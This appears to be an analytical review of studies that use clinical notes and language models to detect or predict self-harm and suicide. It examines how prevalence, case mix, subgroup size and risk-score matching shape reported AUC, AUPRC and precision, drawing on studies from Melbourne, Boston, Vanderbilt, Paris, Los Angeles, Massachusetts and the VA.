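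Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, trained several models on the same 79,000 or so Melbourne notes and tested them on 369,148 later ones:

| Model | AUPRC |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 |
| Gradient boosting, adapted from the 2022 study | 0.84 |
| ClinicalBERT, a fine-tuned transformer | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression with evidence extracted by a language model | 0.88 |

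The 2022 abstract also gives a precision and a sensitivity of 90% each, but the follow-up gives 0.79 for both. The 90% figures are probably averages over the two classes, self-harm and no self-harm. The follow-up's test set had 79,823 notes and 227 false positives, from which the other numbers can be estimated:

| | Self-harm | No self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Flagged** | 854 | 227 |
| **Not flagged** | 227 | 78,515 |

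For the notes without self-harm, precision and sensitivity are both 99.7%. Averaging 0.997 with 0.79 gives 0.89. The slightly higher values in a preprint of the follow-up, *Portability of an artificial intelligence model for self-harm detection across hospital settings*, give averages of 0.90. If this explanation is right, about one flag in five was wrong, rather than one in ten.

Of the 227 false positives, 53 (23%) described suicidal ideation. The follow-up paper reports this as 23% of the notes classified as self-harm, but the correct figure is about 5%.

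Rozova and colleagues handled the class imbalance mainly through their choice of measure and threshold. They tuned the model for AUPRC and calibrated its probabilities, so that about 30% of notes with a score of 0.3 should be positive. They then chose a threshold of 0.32, which gave the best F1 score.

### An AUPRC cited as an AUC

Bunnell and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.832 for the Melbourne gradient boosting model and 0.801 for a recurrent network, but these are almost certainly AUPRCs. The 2022 abstract reports its main result as a PR-AUC, another name for AUPRC. Two later papers co-authored by Rozova also call the 2022 result an AUPRC, although one gives it as 0.84 and *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 0.85. The follow-up system's actual AUC at the same hospital was 0.99.

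The mistake changes how the studies in that review compare:

| Study | Cited as AUC | Actual AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeid and colleagues | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Cusick and colleagues | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Workman and colleagues | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Rozova and colleagues | 0.832 | about 0.99 (follow-up) |

The Melbourne model should rank close to the top of the four, but it appears to be the worst by a wide margin. Random guessing on the Melbourne data would give an AUPRC of about 0.014, not the 0.5 a reader would assume.

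Both of Chen's papers cite an AUC of 0.88 from Obeid and colleagues as an example of identifying self-harm. The citation names the right measure but is misleading, because 0.88 was the South Carolina network's result for predicting self-harm months ahead, not for detecting it.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Precision can be calculated from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. Suppose a system screens N patients, of whom a share p are cases:

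True positives = N × p × sensitivity

False positives = N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Dividing the true positives by all the flags cancels out N:

precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The Florida prediction network had a sensitivity of 0.557 and a specificity of 0.910, in a test where one patient in three was a case. Here is what the formula gives for 10,000 patients at other prevalences:

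| Prevalence | Cases | Cases found | False flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33.3% | 3,333 | 1,857 | 600 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 557 | 810 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 100 | 56 | 891 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 899 | 0.006 |

At a prevalence of 1%, a clinic would have to follow up 17 flagged patients to reach one who will harm themselves. The network still distinguishes cases from non-cases as well as it did in the test, but it wrongly flags 9% of non-cases, which now outnumber cases 99 to 1.

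This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting, but they may not. The Florida study's controls were mostly ordinary patients. In a psychiatric clinic, many more non-cases would have notes about depression or earlier self-harm, so specificity would probably be lower. Even if specificity stayed the same, the test had only 212 controls, so the 95% confidence interval for specificity is about 0.86 to 0.94. At 1% prevalence, precision could then be from about 4% to 9%.

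### Pregnant women in Boston

*Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records* (Zhong, Karlson and colleagues, 2018), which Workman and colleagues cited, shows the same effect in a search for uncoded cases. The researchers started with 275,843 women who had a pregnancy or delivery code in a Boston hospital network and looked for suicidal thoughts or behaviour during pregnancy or in the 42 days afterwards. Diagnostic codes flagged 196 women.

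To find uncoded cases, the researchers sampled 5,282 women with no code for suicidal behaviour, matched to the coded women by age, race and use of health care. Of these, 1,120 had a relevant term in their notes. The NLP tool cTAKES then classified each mention by whether it was negated, whether it was current and whether it was about the patient. The researchers flagged the 486 women for whom at least a quarter of the mentions were not negated, current and about the patient.

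| Group | Women | Charts reviewed | Confirmed | Estimated cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by codes | 196 | 50 | 38 (76%) | 149 |
| No code, flagged by NLP | 486 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 146 |
| No code, term in notes but not flagged | 634 | 100 | 1 (1%) | 6 |
| No code and no term | 4,162 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The counts of 149 and 146 women are estimates, although the abstract reads as if chart review had confirmed them all. One reviewer read 50 charts from the first group and 100 from the second, and the researchers applied the resulting percentages to the full groups. The 30% used to estimate the second count has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%, or 106 to 192 women.

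The NLP search was much less precise than the codes, but it flagged far more women. At 30% precision, the 486 women it flagged include an estimated 146 cases. At 76% precision, the 196 women flagged by codes include about 149. Adding the NLP search therefore nearly doubles the estimated number of cases, from 149 to 295.

The low precision is mostly due to low prevalence. According to the chart reviews, only about 2.9% of the uncoded women in the sample were cases. The same reviews imply a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%, which give a precision of 30% at that prevalence. If half the women had been cases, precision would have been about 94%.

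The uncoded cases may also have been less obvious. At encounters with suicidal behaviour, 69% of the coded women visited an emergency department, compared with 17% of those flagged by NLP.

The true sensitivity could be far below the estimated 96%. Finding no cases in 100 charts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, there would be 125 missed cases in a group of 4,162 women, and the sensitivity would be 53%.

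The near-doubling depends on how many women without a code the researchers chose to sample. They sampled less than 2% of the 273,410 such women, and a sample twice as large would have produced roughly twice as many new cases. The codes probably missed much more than half of all cases. Zhong and colleagues conclude that relying on codes would have missed nearly half of the confirmed cases, but this compares all the coded women with a small sample of the others. If NLP found cases among the women outside the sample at only a tenth of the sample's rate, there would be about 740 more cases, and the codes would have found only about 14% of the total.

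### Similar AUCs, different precision

AUC compares one case with one non-case at a time, so it doesn't reflect these differences. When cases are rare, it also gives little weight to the thresholds that anyone would use. In the Melbourne follow-up's test set, a 1% false positive rate would mean 787 false flags, nearly as many as the 854 correct ones. The useful thresholds therefore all lie in roughly the first hundredth of the ROC plot's width, which can add at most 0.01 to the AUC.

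Chen and colleagues provide a good example. In their system, a language model picks out possible self-harm notes and extracts evidence from them, and a logistic regression makes the final decision. They trained the regression only on notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital and applied it unchanged at two other hospitals:

| | Royal Melbourne | Latrobe (regional) | Sunshine (suburban) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
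| Prevalence | 1.37% | 1.68% | 1.06% |
| AUC | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| AUPRC | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.816 |
| Precision | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.710 |
| Sensitivity | 0.815 | 0.838 | 0.846 |

Royal Melbourne and Sunshine have the same AUC, but 16% of flags are wrong at Royal Melbourne and 29% at Sunshine. Sunshine's lower prevalence explains only part of this gap. With Royal Melbourne's sensitivity and specificity, precision at Sunshine would have been about 0.80 instead of 0.71. The rest comes from Sunshine's higher false positive rate, which is about 0.37%, compared with 0.22% at Royal Melbourne. This difference disappears if specificity is rounded to a whole percentage.

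Some of the system's apparent errors at Sunshine may be annotation errors. Some of the false positives that Chen and colleagues reviewed were notes that described an overdose with suicidal intent but had a negative reference label. Retraining the regression on Sunshine's own notes raised the AUPRC only to 0.824, so moving the system between hospitals was not the main reason for the lower score.

The gradient boosting system in the 2026 follow-up lost more performance when it was moved to Latrobe. Its AUC there was still 0.99, but its AUPRC fell from 0.84 to 0.78, even though self-harm was slightly more common at Latrobe, which should have raised the AUPRC. Differences in wording may be one reason. Chen, Conway and colleagues compared average word and phrase frequencies at the two hospitals on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. The similarity was 0.82 for single words but 0.47 for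 three-word phrases, and the system uses both.

Rozova and colleagues also trained a model only on Latrobe notes. It matched the original AUPRC only when trained on all six years of notes, from 2012 to 2017, which included about 171,000 notes but fewer than 3,000 cases of self-harm.

### Predicting suicide attempts at Vanderbilt

Self-harm is rare in triage notes, but a suicide attempt within a month of an ordinary medical visit is much rarer. *Enhancing Suicide Attempt Risk Prediction Models with Temporal Clinical Note Features* describes work to improve a prediction model already in use at Vanderbilt, which is based on diagnoses, medications, procedures and demographics. The researchers grouped visits no more than three days apart into clusters. Their test set had 471,936 clusters, and a code for a suicide attempt followed within 30 days in 480 of them, or 0.1%.

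Without notes, the AUPRC was 0.015. Adding medical terms from the notes raised it to between 0.028 and 0.056, depending on the model and on how the researchers grouped the notes by time. Random guessing would have scored 0.001, so the best model's score was about 55 times chance. Melbourne's AUPRC was much higher, at 0.84, but that was about 61 times chance there, a similar improvement.

The Vanderbilt model is still much further from perfect than the Melbourne one, because a perfect system would score nearly 1,000 times the chance level at Vanderbilt but only 73 times the chance level in Melbourne. AUPRCs from samples with different prevalences are hard to compare even after dividing by the chance level.

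The best model also depends on the measure. A recurrent network had the highest AUPRC, which gives more weight to the very top of the risk ranking. But a random forest placed 90.6% of the attempts in its highest-risk tenth of visit clusters, compared with 80.0% for the network and 72.7% for the model without notes. Anyone who wanted to offer an inexpensive intervention to a tenth of patients might reasonably prefer the random forest.

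Even so, about 99% of the visit clusters in that top tenth were not followed by a recorded attempt within 30 days. The researchers also measured precision at 95% specificity, where it could not exceed 2% even if the model identified every attempt, because attempts were so rare.

Extending the prediction period from 30 days to a year raised AUPRC but lowered AUC. A longer period includes more attempts, and the higher prevalence can raise AUPRC even if the model ranks patients less well. Whether prediction over a year looks easier or harder than prediction over 30 days therefore depends on which metric is used.

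### Resampling the training data and the test data

When positives are rare, developers often repeat them in the training data or leave out most of the negatives. They can also give errors on positives more weight, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained ClinicalBERT. These methods increase the rare class's influence on training, but they don't add any new examples of it.

They also make the model's probabilities too high. If developers keep only a fraction r of the negatives, chosen at random, the correct odds are:

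true odds = r × the model's odds

If 1.4% of notes are positive and developers train on all of them but only one in 70 of the negatives, the two classes are about equal in size. A note that the model scores at 0.5 then has model odds of 1 to 1, but its true odds are 1 to 70, or a probability of about 1.4%. Developers can correct for this by dividing the model's odds by 70 or by calibrating the model on notes with the original mix. The ranking of the notes stays the same, so resampling the training data doesn't invalidate a test on notes with the original mix.

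Resampling the test data, by contrast, can inflate precision. If the Melbourne follow-up's test set were reduced to all 1,081 positive notes and 1,081 randomly chosen negatives, the system would still find 854 positives, but the expected number of false positives would fall from 227 to 3. Precision would rise from 79% to 99.6% with no change to the system or its threshold. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC would stay about the same, so readers couldn't tell from them that the precision was unrealistic.

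Testing on a case-control sample also raises precision, because cases make up a larger share of the sample than they do in routine care. The Florida detection network had a precision of 0.93 in a test where 35% of patients were cases. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be about 0.25 at Melbourne's prevalence of 1.4%. The Melbourne system's precision was 0.79 in its follow-up, although the two systems' AUCs are almost the same (0.987 for Florida and 0.99 for Melbourne). This comparison is rough because the Florida network classified patients and the Melbourne system classified visits.

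Chen and colleagues avoided this kind of error, although their language model discarded about 94% of the notes and so raised the share of self-harm among the rest to between 21% and 27%. For the final test, the researchers put the discarded notes back and assigned them a zero probability of self-harm, so the 2% to 3% of cases that the language model had missed counted against the system.

### Counting suicide attempts in Paris

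Public health agencies tracking trends need an accurate count more than they need every flag to be correct. The ratio of flags to true cases equals sensitivity divided by precision, so when sensitivity and precision are equal, missed cases and false flags cancel out and the count is right. In the preprint of the Melbourne follow-up, an earlier version of the system had a sensitivity of 0.83 and a precision of 0.57 at the regional hospital, which would overstate the number of self-harm cases by 46%. The published version, with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a precision of 0.71, would overstate it by only 3%, although its errors varied over the years.

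*Natural language processing of multi-hospital electronic health records for public health surveillance* (Bey, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) counted hospital stays caused by suicide attempts at fifteen Paris university hospitals. The system, which combines rules with machine learning, flagged 14,023 of 2,911,920 stays (0.5%) between August 2017 and June 2022. Its precision was about 0.85, compared with 0.51 for a system that used only rules.

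At this prevalence, a precision of 0.85 requires an extremely high specificity, with only about 2,100 false flags among 2.9 million stays, a false positive rate of 0.07%. A specificity of 99.5%, which would be excellent in most of the studies above, would have produced about 14,500 false flags, more than all the flags the system raised in total.

The number of flagged stays rose from about 192 a month before the pandemic to 288 a month afterwards, rising most steeply among girls aged 8 to 17. Precision was 0.85 in the first period and 0.86 in the second, so an increase in false flags is unlikely to explain the rise. But these precision estimates come from only 85 and 77 stays, and the annotators often disagreed about which flags were wrong.

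Bey and colleagues reviewed only samples of flagged stays, so they could not measure sensitivity. If doctors began to describe suicide attempts more explicitly during the pandemic, the system would have found a larger share of them, and the count would have risen without any increase in attempts. The rise also appeared with the rule-based system, even though about half of its flags were wrong. But that system depends on the doctors' wording too.

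## Children's emergency visits in Los Angeles: accuracy across patient groups

In Paris, the number of flagged hospital stays rose most steeply among girls aged 8 to 17. Comparisons between groups are reliable only if the system misses about the same share of cases in each. In *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, Edgcomb, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy separately for 20 demographic groups and 15 groups of diagnoses among children in Los Angeles. Diagnostic codes were far less accurate for some groups than for others. Using the rest of the record, including the notes, removed much of the difference.

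### The visits and their labels

The study covers 3,828 visits that patients aged 6 to 17 made to two University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) emergency departments between October 2017 and October 2019. The dates in the abstract, June 2022 to October 2024, are when people labelled the records.

The researchers used each child's most recent visit with some sign of a mental health problem, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, an involuntary hold or a positive answer to a nurse's screening question. Each child appears only once, so accuracy by visit is the same as accuracy by patient.

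Two annotators reviewed the structured data and all 28,861 notes (kappa 0.93), and child psychiatrists settled their disagreements. A visit counted as positive if it involved suicidal thoughts, preparations for suicide, an attempt, or self-injury without a wish to die. By this definition, 1,760 visits (46.0%) were positive. Precision is much higher at this prevalence than it would be among all emergency visits.

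Because people labelled every visit, the study could measure sensitivity, which partial verification made impossible at Vanderbilt. The sample leaves out children who came for another reason and never mentioned suicide, as well as children whose self-inflicted cuts staff recorded as ordinary injuries, with no sign of a mental health problem. So codes probably miss more cases in the whole department than in this sample.

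### How sentences and notes become a visit score

The researchers set aside 724 visits to develop three ways of scoring text. Annotators had marked individual phrases about suicidality and self-injury in these visits. Two of the methods compare new sentences with the marked ones:

1. A pretrained model converts every sentence into a vector.
2. For each sentence in a new visit, the system finds the five labelled sentences with the closest vectors.
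3. The average of those five labels is the sentence's score.
4. The average over all sentences is the visit's score.

One version uses a general-purpose model for the vectors and the other uses a model trained on medical text.

The third method prompts Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to rate each note from −3 (suicidality or self-injury definitely absent) to +3 (definitely present). Each visit gets the highest rating among its notes.

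Averaging sentence scores can dilute a clear statement in a long record of unrelated care. The visits had about 160 sentences each. If four of 160 sentences score 1 and the rest score 0, the visit's score is 0.025, but the same four sentences in a record of 40 would give 0.10. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but one badly misread note can then make the visit's score wrong, and visits had seven or eight notes on average.

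A random forest then turned the scores, the structured data or both into a probability. The researchers tested it by cross-validation on the other 3,104 visits, repeatedly training it on nine-tenths of them and testing it on the remaining tenth until every visit had been tested. They did not test it at another health system.

### Text compared with structured data

| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
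| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide-related codes and chief concern | 0.865 | 0.852–0.879 |
| The same, plus suicide screening answers | 0.935 | 0.925–0.944 |
| The same codes and chief concern, plus psychiatric diagnoses | 0.934 | 0.924–0.943 |
| All structured data | 0.965 | 0.958–0.972 |
| Text only, general sentence vectors | 0.956 | 0.948–0.964 |
| Text only, Llama | 0.962 | 0.955–0.969 |
| Text only, medical sentence vectors | 0.970 | 0.964–0.977 |
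| All structured data and medical sentence vectors | 0.970 | 0.964–0.977 |
| All structured data and Llama | 0.977 | 0.971–0.982 |

Using the text of notes worked much better than using codes and chief concern (the main reason for the visit, recorded on arrival), but not clearly better than using all the structured data together. Some of those data record suicidality almost as directly as a note does. Nurses at these hospitals use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions about suicidal thoughts and acts, and enter the answers in a form. Other fields record involuntary holds and whether the child went on to a psychiatric ward.

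High accuracy is possible without the questionnaire, though. *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Pediatric Suicide-Related Emergency Department Visits* (Edgcomb, Olde Loohuis and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.975 on 2,702 visits from the same hospitals and years. The structured data it describes include diagnoses, medication, laboratory tests and holds, but not the questionnaire.

The differences among the better methods are small. Medical sentence vectors outperformed Llama (p = 0.03), but Llama outperformed the vectors when each was combined with structured data (p = 0.04). Ten sets of inputs allow 45 pairwise comparisons, so a couple of results like these could easily arise by chance.

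The baseline AUC of 0.865 may be too low. The 2026 sample was 42% larger than the 2024 sample but had only one more visit with a suicide-related chief concern (708 versus 707). The 2024 sample was a random subset of the eligible children, while the 2026 study included all of them, so the 1,126 additional visits should have included nearly 300 with such a concern. The researchers may have changed the definition, or some of the data may have been missing. In 2024, codes, chief concern and basic demographics had an AUC of 0.894. Compared with that figure, the best combination improves the AUC by 0.083 instead of 0.112.

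### Which children the codes miss

The AUC using only codes and chief concern was 0.821 for children aged 6 to 12 and 0.880 for adolescents. The age difference appeared only in boys, whose AUC was 0.753 in the younger group and 0.847 in the older one. For girls it was 0.903 and 0.902.

| Group | Codes and chief concern | All structured data and Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12 | 0.684 (0.579–0.789) | 0.965 |
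| Black boys aged 6 to 12 | 0.754 (0.630–0.877) | 0.959 |
| Intellectual disability | 0.568 (0.410–0.726) | 0.933 (0.854–1.000) |
| Autism | 0.736 (0.686–0.787) | 0.936 (0.909–0.963) |
| Disruptive or impulse control disorders | 0.703 (0.635–0.772) | 0.858 (0.809–0.908) |
| Psychotic disorders | 0.718 (0.626–0.811) | 0.867 (0.803–0.931) |
| Depressive disorders | 0.896 (0.878–0.915) | 0.963 (0.953–0.973) |

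In the 2024 study, codes or chief concern identified 59% of the positive visits at ages 6 to 9, 69% at ages 10 to 12 and 88% at ages 13 to 15. The errors with younger children arose because staff often failed to record suicidality. They seldom recorded it when it was absent, and specificity stayed between 97% and 99% across the age groups. The researchers give the example of a preteen who runs into traffic with a stated wish to die and is given a code for an unspecified injury or an impulse control disorder. Children aged 6 to 12 made up 33% of the true cases in 2024 but only 28% of those identified by codes or chief concern, so a surveillance report based on these records would understate the problem in this age group.

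*Assessing Detection of Children With Suicide-Related Emergencies* found a similar pattern by sex among 600 visits. Codes and chief concern together missed 38 of 123 boys with suicidality or self-injury (31%) and 26 of 161 girls (16%).

Adding the rest of the record to the codes reduced the range of AUCs across diagnoses from 0.328 to 0.115, and across demographic groups from 0.285 to 0.100. Errors fell proportionally more for depressive disorders than for disruptive disorders. The share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 10.4% with codes alone to 3.7% with the best combination for depressive disorders, and from 29.7% to 14.2% for disruptive disorders. The error rate for disruptive disorders was therefore 2.9 times the rate for depressive disorders with codes alone, and 3.8 times with the best combination.

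One possible reason is that negative visits in these groups look much like positive ones. If police bring in a child who has attacked a parent, the visit may involve an involuntary hold, sedating medication and a psychiatric admission, and the notes will discuss danger at length. Grouping children by diagnoses from the same visit may also contribute. A doctor who attributes a child's behaviour to a conduct disorder may be less likely to add a self-harm code, which would put children with missing codes into the conduct disorder group.

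### Wide intervals in small groups

Only 66 of the 3,828 children had a diagnosis of intellectual disability, so the test visits included about 54 of them. Codes and chief concern could be useless for this group or about as accurate as they are for children with psychotic disorders, because the interval runs from 0.410 to 0.726. The interval for the best combination is 0.854 to 1.000.

The figure for Hispanic boys is uncertain too. Its interval includes 0.753, the value for all boys aged 6 to 12, so the study doesn't establish that codes work worse for Hispanic boys than for other boys of that age. The improvement from 0.684 to 0.965 is better supported, because both figures describe the same children. The improvement may still be somewhat exaggerated, because 0.684 is among the lowest of 20 uncertain estimates and is therefore likely to be low partly by chance.

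*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) shows how to treat such a result. The model's lowest AUC by ethnicity was 0.822, for Hispanic and Latino patients, but the interval around it included the estimates for every other ethnic group. The researchers drew no firm conclusion and called for more testing before anyone used the model.

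The evidence of lower accuracy is stronger for disruptive and psychotic disorders. The upper ends of their intervals, 0.908 and 0.931, are below the lower end of the interval for depressive disorders, 0.953.

### How case mix changes the AUC

Case mix is the make-up of the group on which researchers test a system, including how closely the negatives resemble the positives. The AUC averages over all pairs of a positive and a negative, so if a share *h* of the negatives is hard to classify:

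AUC = (1 − h) × AUC against easy negatives + h × AUC against hard negatives

Suppose a system gives positive visits an average score of 3. Easy negatives, such as children with exam nerves, average 0. Hard negatives, such as children with an old suicide attempt who have come in with a panic attack, average 2. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where d is the difference between the averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives this kind of relationship and checks it on hospital data. The AUC is 0.98 against the easy negatives and 0.76 against the hard ones. With a threshold of 1.5, different mixtures give these results:

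| Share of hard negatives | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The system has not changed, and prevalence does not affect these numbers. The mix of positive cases affects them in the same way, because an overdose is easier to recognise than a passing remark about wanting to disappear.

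The effect can be large in real data. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a heart disease model whose AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. The model's inputs vary more when patients' ages do, which makes the patients easier to rank by risk.

Case mix can also make a gap between groups look larger. In the 2024 study, codes and chief concern had an AUC of 0.859 for Black patients and 0.901 for white patients, a difference of 0.042. The difference was smaller within each age group, at 0.024 for children and 0.010 for adolescents. Part of the overall gap probably arose because codes work less well for children under 13, who made up 40% of the Black patients and 31% of the white patients.

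A lower AUC in one group therefore doesn't prove that a system could do better for that group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose characteristics differ. They also warn against treating equal performance as proof of fairness. For young children in Los Angeles, specificity was stable, so negative cases that are harder to classify are an unlikely explanation, and the missing codes are a failing. For children with psychotic disorders, the AUC alone doesn't show whether the cases are harder or the system is worse.

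High AUCs within each group don't guarantee that one threshold will suit everyone either. For example, a system might score positive adolescents 4, negative adolescents 3, positive children 2 and negative children 1. Its AUC would be perfect within each age group, but if the four groups were equally large, its overall AUC would be only 0.75, because every negative adolescent would outrank every positive child. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) found that combining groups can even reverse a comparison between two methods. In 66 of 595 pairs of methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty, one method had the higher AUC on each of four tasks but the lower AUC on some mixture of them. The text methods in Los Angeles differed only slightly, and their ranking might likewise change at a hospital with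 different patients.

If UCLA applied its system to all emergency visits, the AUC might well rise, because most of the added negatives would be easy to classify, such as visits for broken wrists. But sensitivity could fall, because the added positives would be children who had shown no obvious sign of a mental health problem. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, write that sensitivity typically falls and specificity rises when a test moves to a population with lower prevalence.

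### Adolescents already in a psychiatric hospital

Carson, Mullin and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of suicidal behavior among psychiatrically hospitalized adolescents using natural language processing*, reported an AUC of just 0.68. Their patients were aged 12 to 20 and on a psychiatric ward in Massachusetts, so those without suicidal behavior were also seriously ill.

The target was also different, since it came from a confidential survey that asked patients how many times they had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. Of the 241 patients who took part, 73 had notes in the same health system from the year before admission, and 27 of these (37%) reported an attempt. The system converted the notes into codes for medical concepts, and a random forest classified each note. The system counted a patient as positive if more than 20% of their notes were positive.

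The researchers trained the final model on 58 patients and tested it on 15:

| Share of notes required | Reported attempts found | Other patients wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (chosen) | 5 of 6 | 7 of 9 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

They chose 20% to favour sensitivity. Precision was 0.42, while flagging all 15 patients would have given 0.40. Because there were so few patients, the 95% confidence interval for the AUC is wide, roughly 0.39 to 0.97 by a standard approximation. That interval includes both chance and almost the whole range of results from Los Angeles.

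Results were worse in cross-validation on the 58 training patients than in the final test. At the same cutoff, average sensitivity was 0.72 and average specificity was 0.26. Their sum, 0.98, is slightly below the 1 expected from flagging patients at random.

Some suicide attempts may not have been in the notes. Patients may have hidden an attempt from their clinicians, and Carson and colleagues cite a British survey in which 20% of adolescents reported self-harm that their records did not contain. Other patients may have made the attempt after their last note, perhaps just before admission. The study's own survey did not ask for dates, so the researchers could not tell whether the system was detecting past attempts or predicting later ones.

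### Separating the population from the target

The Massachusetts and Los Angeles studies differ in their patients, their targets and the amount of training data. Comparing 0.68 with 0.97 doesn't show how much each difference matters, but other results give some idea.

The UCLA subgroups show how accuracy falls in a harder population when the target stays the same. The best combination's AUC was 0.977 overall and about 0.86 for children with disruptive or psychotic disorders, roughly 0.11 lower. Carson's AUC is another 0.18 lower.

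The 2024 study shows how accuracy changes with the target when the patients stay the same. With all structured data, the AUC was 0.975 for any suicidality or self-injury, 0.868 for suicidal ideation, 0.859 for attempts or preparations, and 0.801 for self-injury without suicidal intent. The three narrower targets are harder because a visit for one kind of self-injury counts as a negative for the others. All three were still in the record, which wasn't necessarily true of the attempts in Carson's survey.

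In *Identifying Suicidal Adolescents from Mental Health Records Using Natural Language Processing*, Velupillai, Epstein and colleagues (2019) also studied adolescents in psychiatric care, but looked only for documented suicidality. They applied word lists and negation rules to records from South London. On 100 test patients, their best versions had F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.41 for flagging everyone. Carson's system had an F1 score of 0.56, slightly below the 0.57 for flagging everyone in that study.

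This suggests that being in psychiatric care doesn't by itself make suicidality hard to detect, and that Carson's target was a large part of the difficulty. But the populations differ, since South London's young patients were not necessarily in hospital. Also, 66 of the 100 had no relevant documentation, so most of the negatives were easy to classify.

Clinicians could better separate the causes by reading the notes of Carson's 73 patients and labeling every documented attempt. Scoring the same system against both the survey and these labels would isolate the effect of changing the target. Even without retesting the system, the labels would show how many of the 27 reported attempts were documented in the notes.

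## Veterans who died by suicide: prediction among patients of similar risk

Carson's system had a hard task partly because all the adolescents were seriously ill. Researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) deliberately made their test hard by comparing veterans who died by suicide with living veterans who had the same estimated risk under an existing model.

That model is REACH-VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment), a logistic regression that uses 61 structured variables, such as diagnoses, medication, use of services and demographics, but no text from notes. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, the VA runs it every month to estimate each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. It flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest estimated risk, about 6,800 a month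 in 2021. Clinicians then contact each of these patients and review their treatment, as *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* describes.

*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* found that the model missed 98.1% of suicides and had a precision of 0.05%, which is low mainly because suicide is so rare. If the evaluation used the usual 0.1% cutoff, the flagged patients still died by suicide at about 19 times the average rate. The VA researchers wanted to know whether clinical notes could help identify the veterans the model missed.

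### Controls with the same risk score

Levis, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Natural Language Processing to Improve Electronic Health Record Suicide Risk Prediction*, identified 4,584 VA patients who died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. For each patient, they looked for five controls who attended the same VA facility, were in the same REACH-VET percentile at the time of the death, and were still alive. They found 22,657 in total. Levy and colleagues (2026) used the same patients, as did Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026) in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*.

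Matching patients on a risk score removes the differences that the score captures. When Dimambro and colleagues ran REACH-VET alone on the matched patients, its AUC was 0.50. It does much better among VA patients in general. Of the 4,584 veterans who died, 451 were in the top 1% of risk, 2,091 in the next 23% and 2,042 in the remaining 76%. Ranking all patients by these three tiers alone would give an AUC of about 0.67, and the full percentiles should do better.

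The same thing happens with any text that correlates with the score. In an invented example, the score has two levels and a system only checks whether the word "suicide" appears in a patient's notes. Among high-score patients, the word appears in the notes of 60% of those who die by suicide and 50% of the others. Among low-score patients, the figures are 20% and 10%.

| | 100 suicides | 100 ordinary controls | 100 matched controls |
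| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High score | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Low score | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Word in notes | 52 | 18 | 42 |

For a yes-or-no sign, such as whether a word appears in a patient's notes, the AUC is ½ + ½ × (share of cases with the sign − share of controls with it). The risk score has an AUC of 0.80 against ordinary controls and 0.50 against controls matched on that score. The word's AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.55, even though the notes of the people who died are the same in both comparisons. Most of the word's accuracy above chance against ordinary controls came from its appearing more often in the notes of high-score patients, whether or not they died.

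Adding the word to the score raises the AUC among ordinary patients by less than 0.02, to 0.82. The AUC of 0.55 in the matched sample is 0.05 above chance, but that difference isn't the amount the word would add to the score's AUC.

The best model from Levis and colleagues, a random forest on weighted word counts from the last 30 days of notes, had an AUC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.72). They call this a 19% improvement over REACH-VET. The 19% is the difference between 0.69 and the 0.50 that matching produced. Adding the text to REACH-VET for all patients would probably raise the AUC by much less.

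Levis and colleagues also report that, among the 0.1% of patients one model ranked at highest risk, the suicide rate was six times that of the whole sample. The 30-day test set had about 5,300 patients, so this group was about five people. One in six patients in the sample had died by suicide, so a sixfold rate is the highest possible and means that everyone in the group had died by suicide. The researchers acknowledge that the sample size may have affected this figure.

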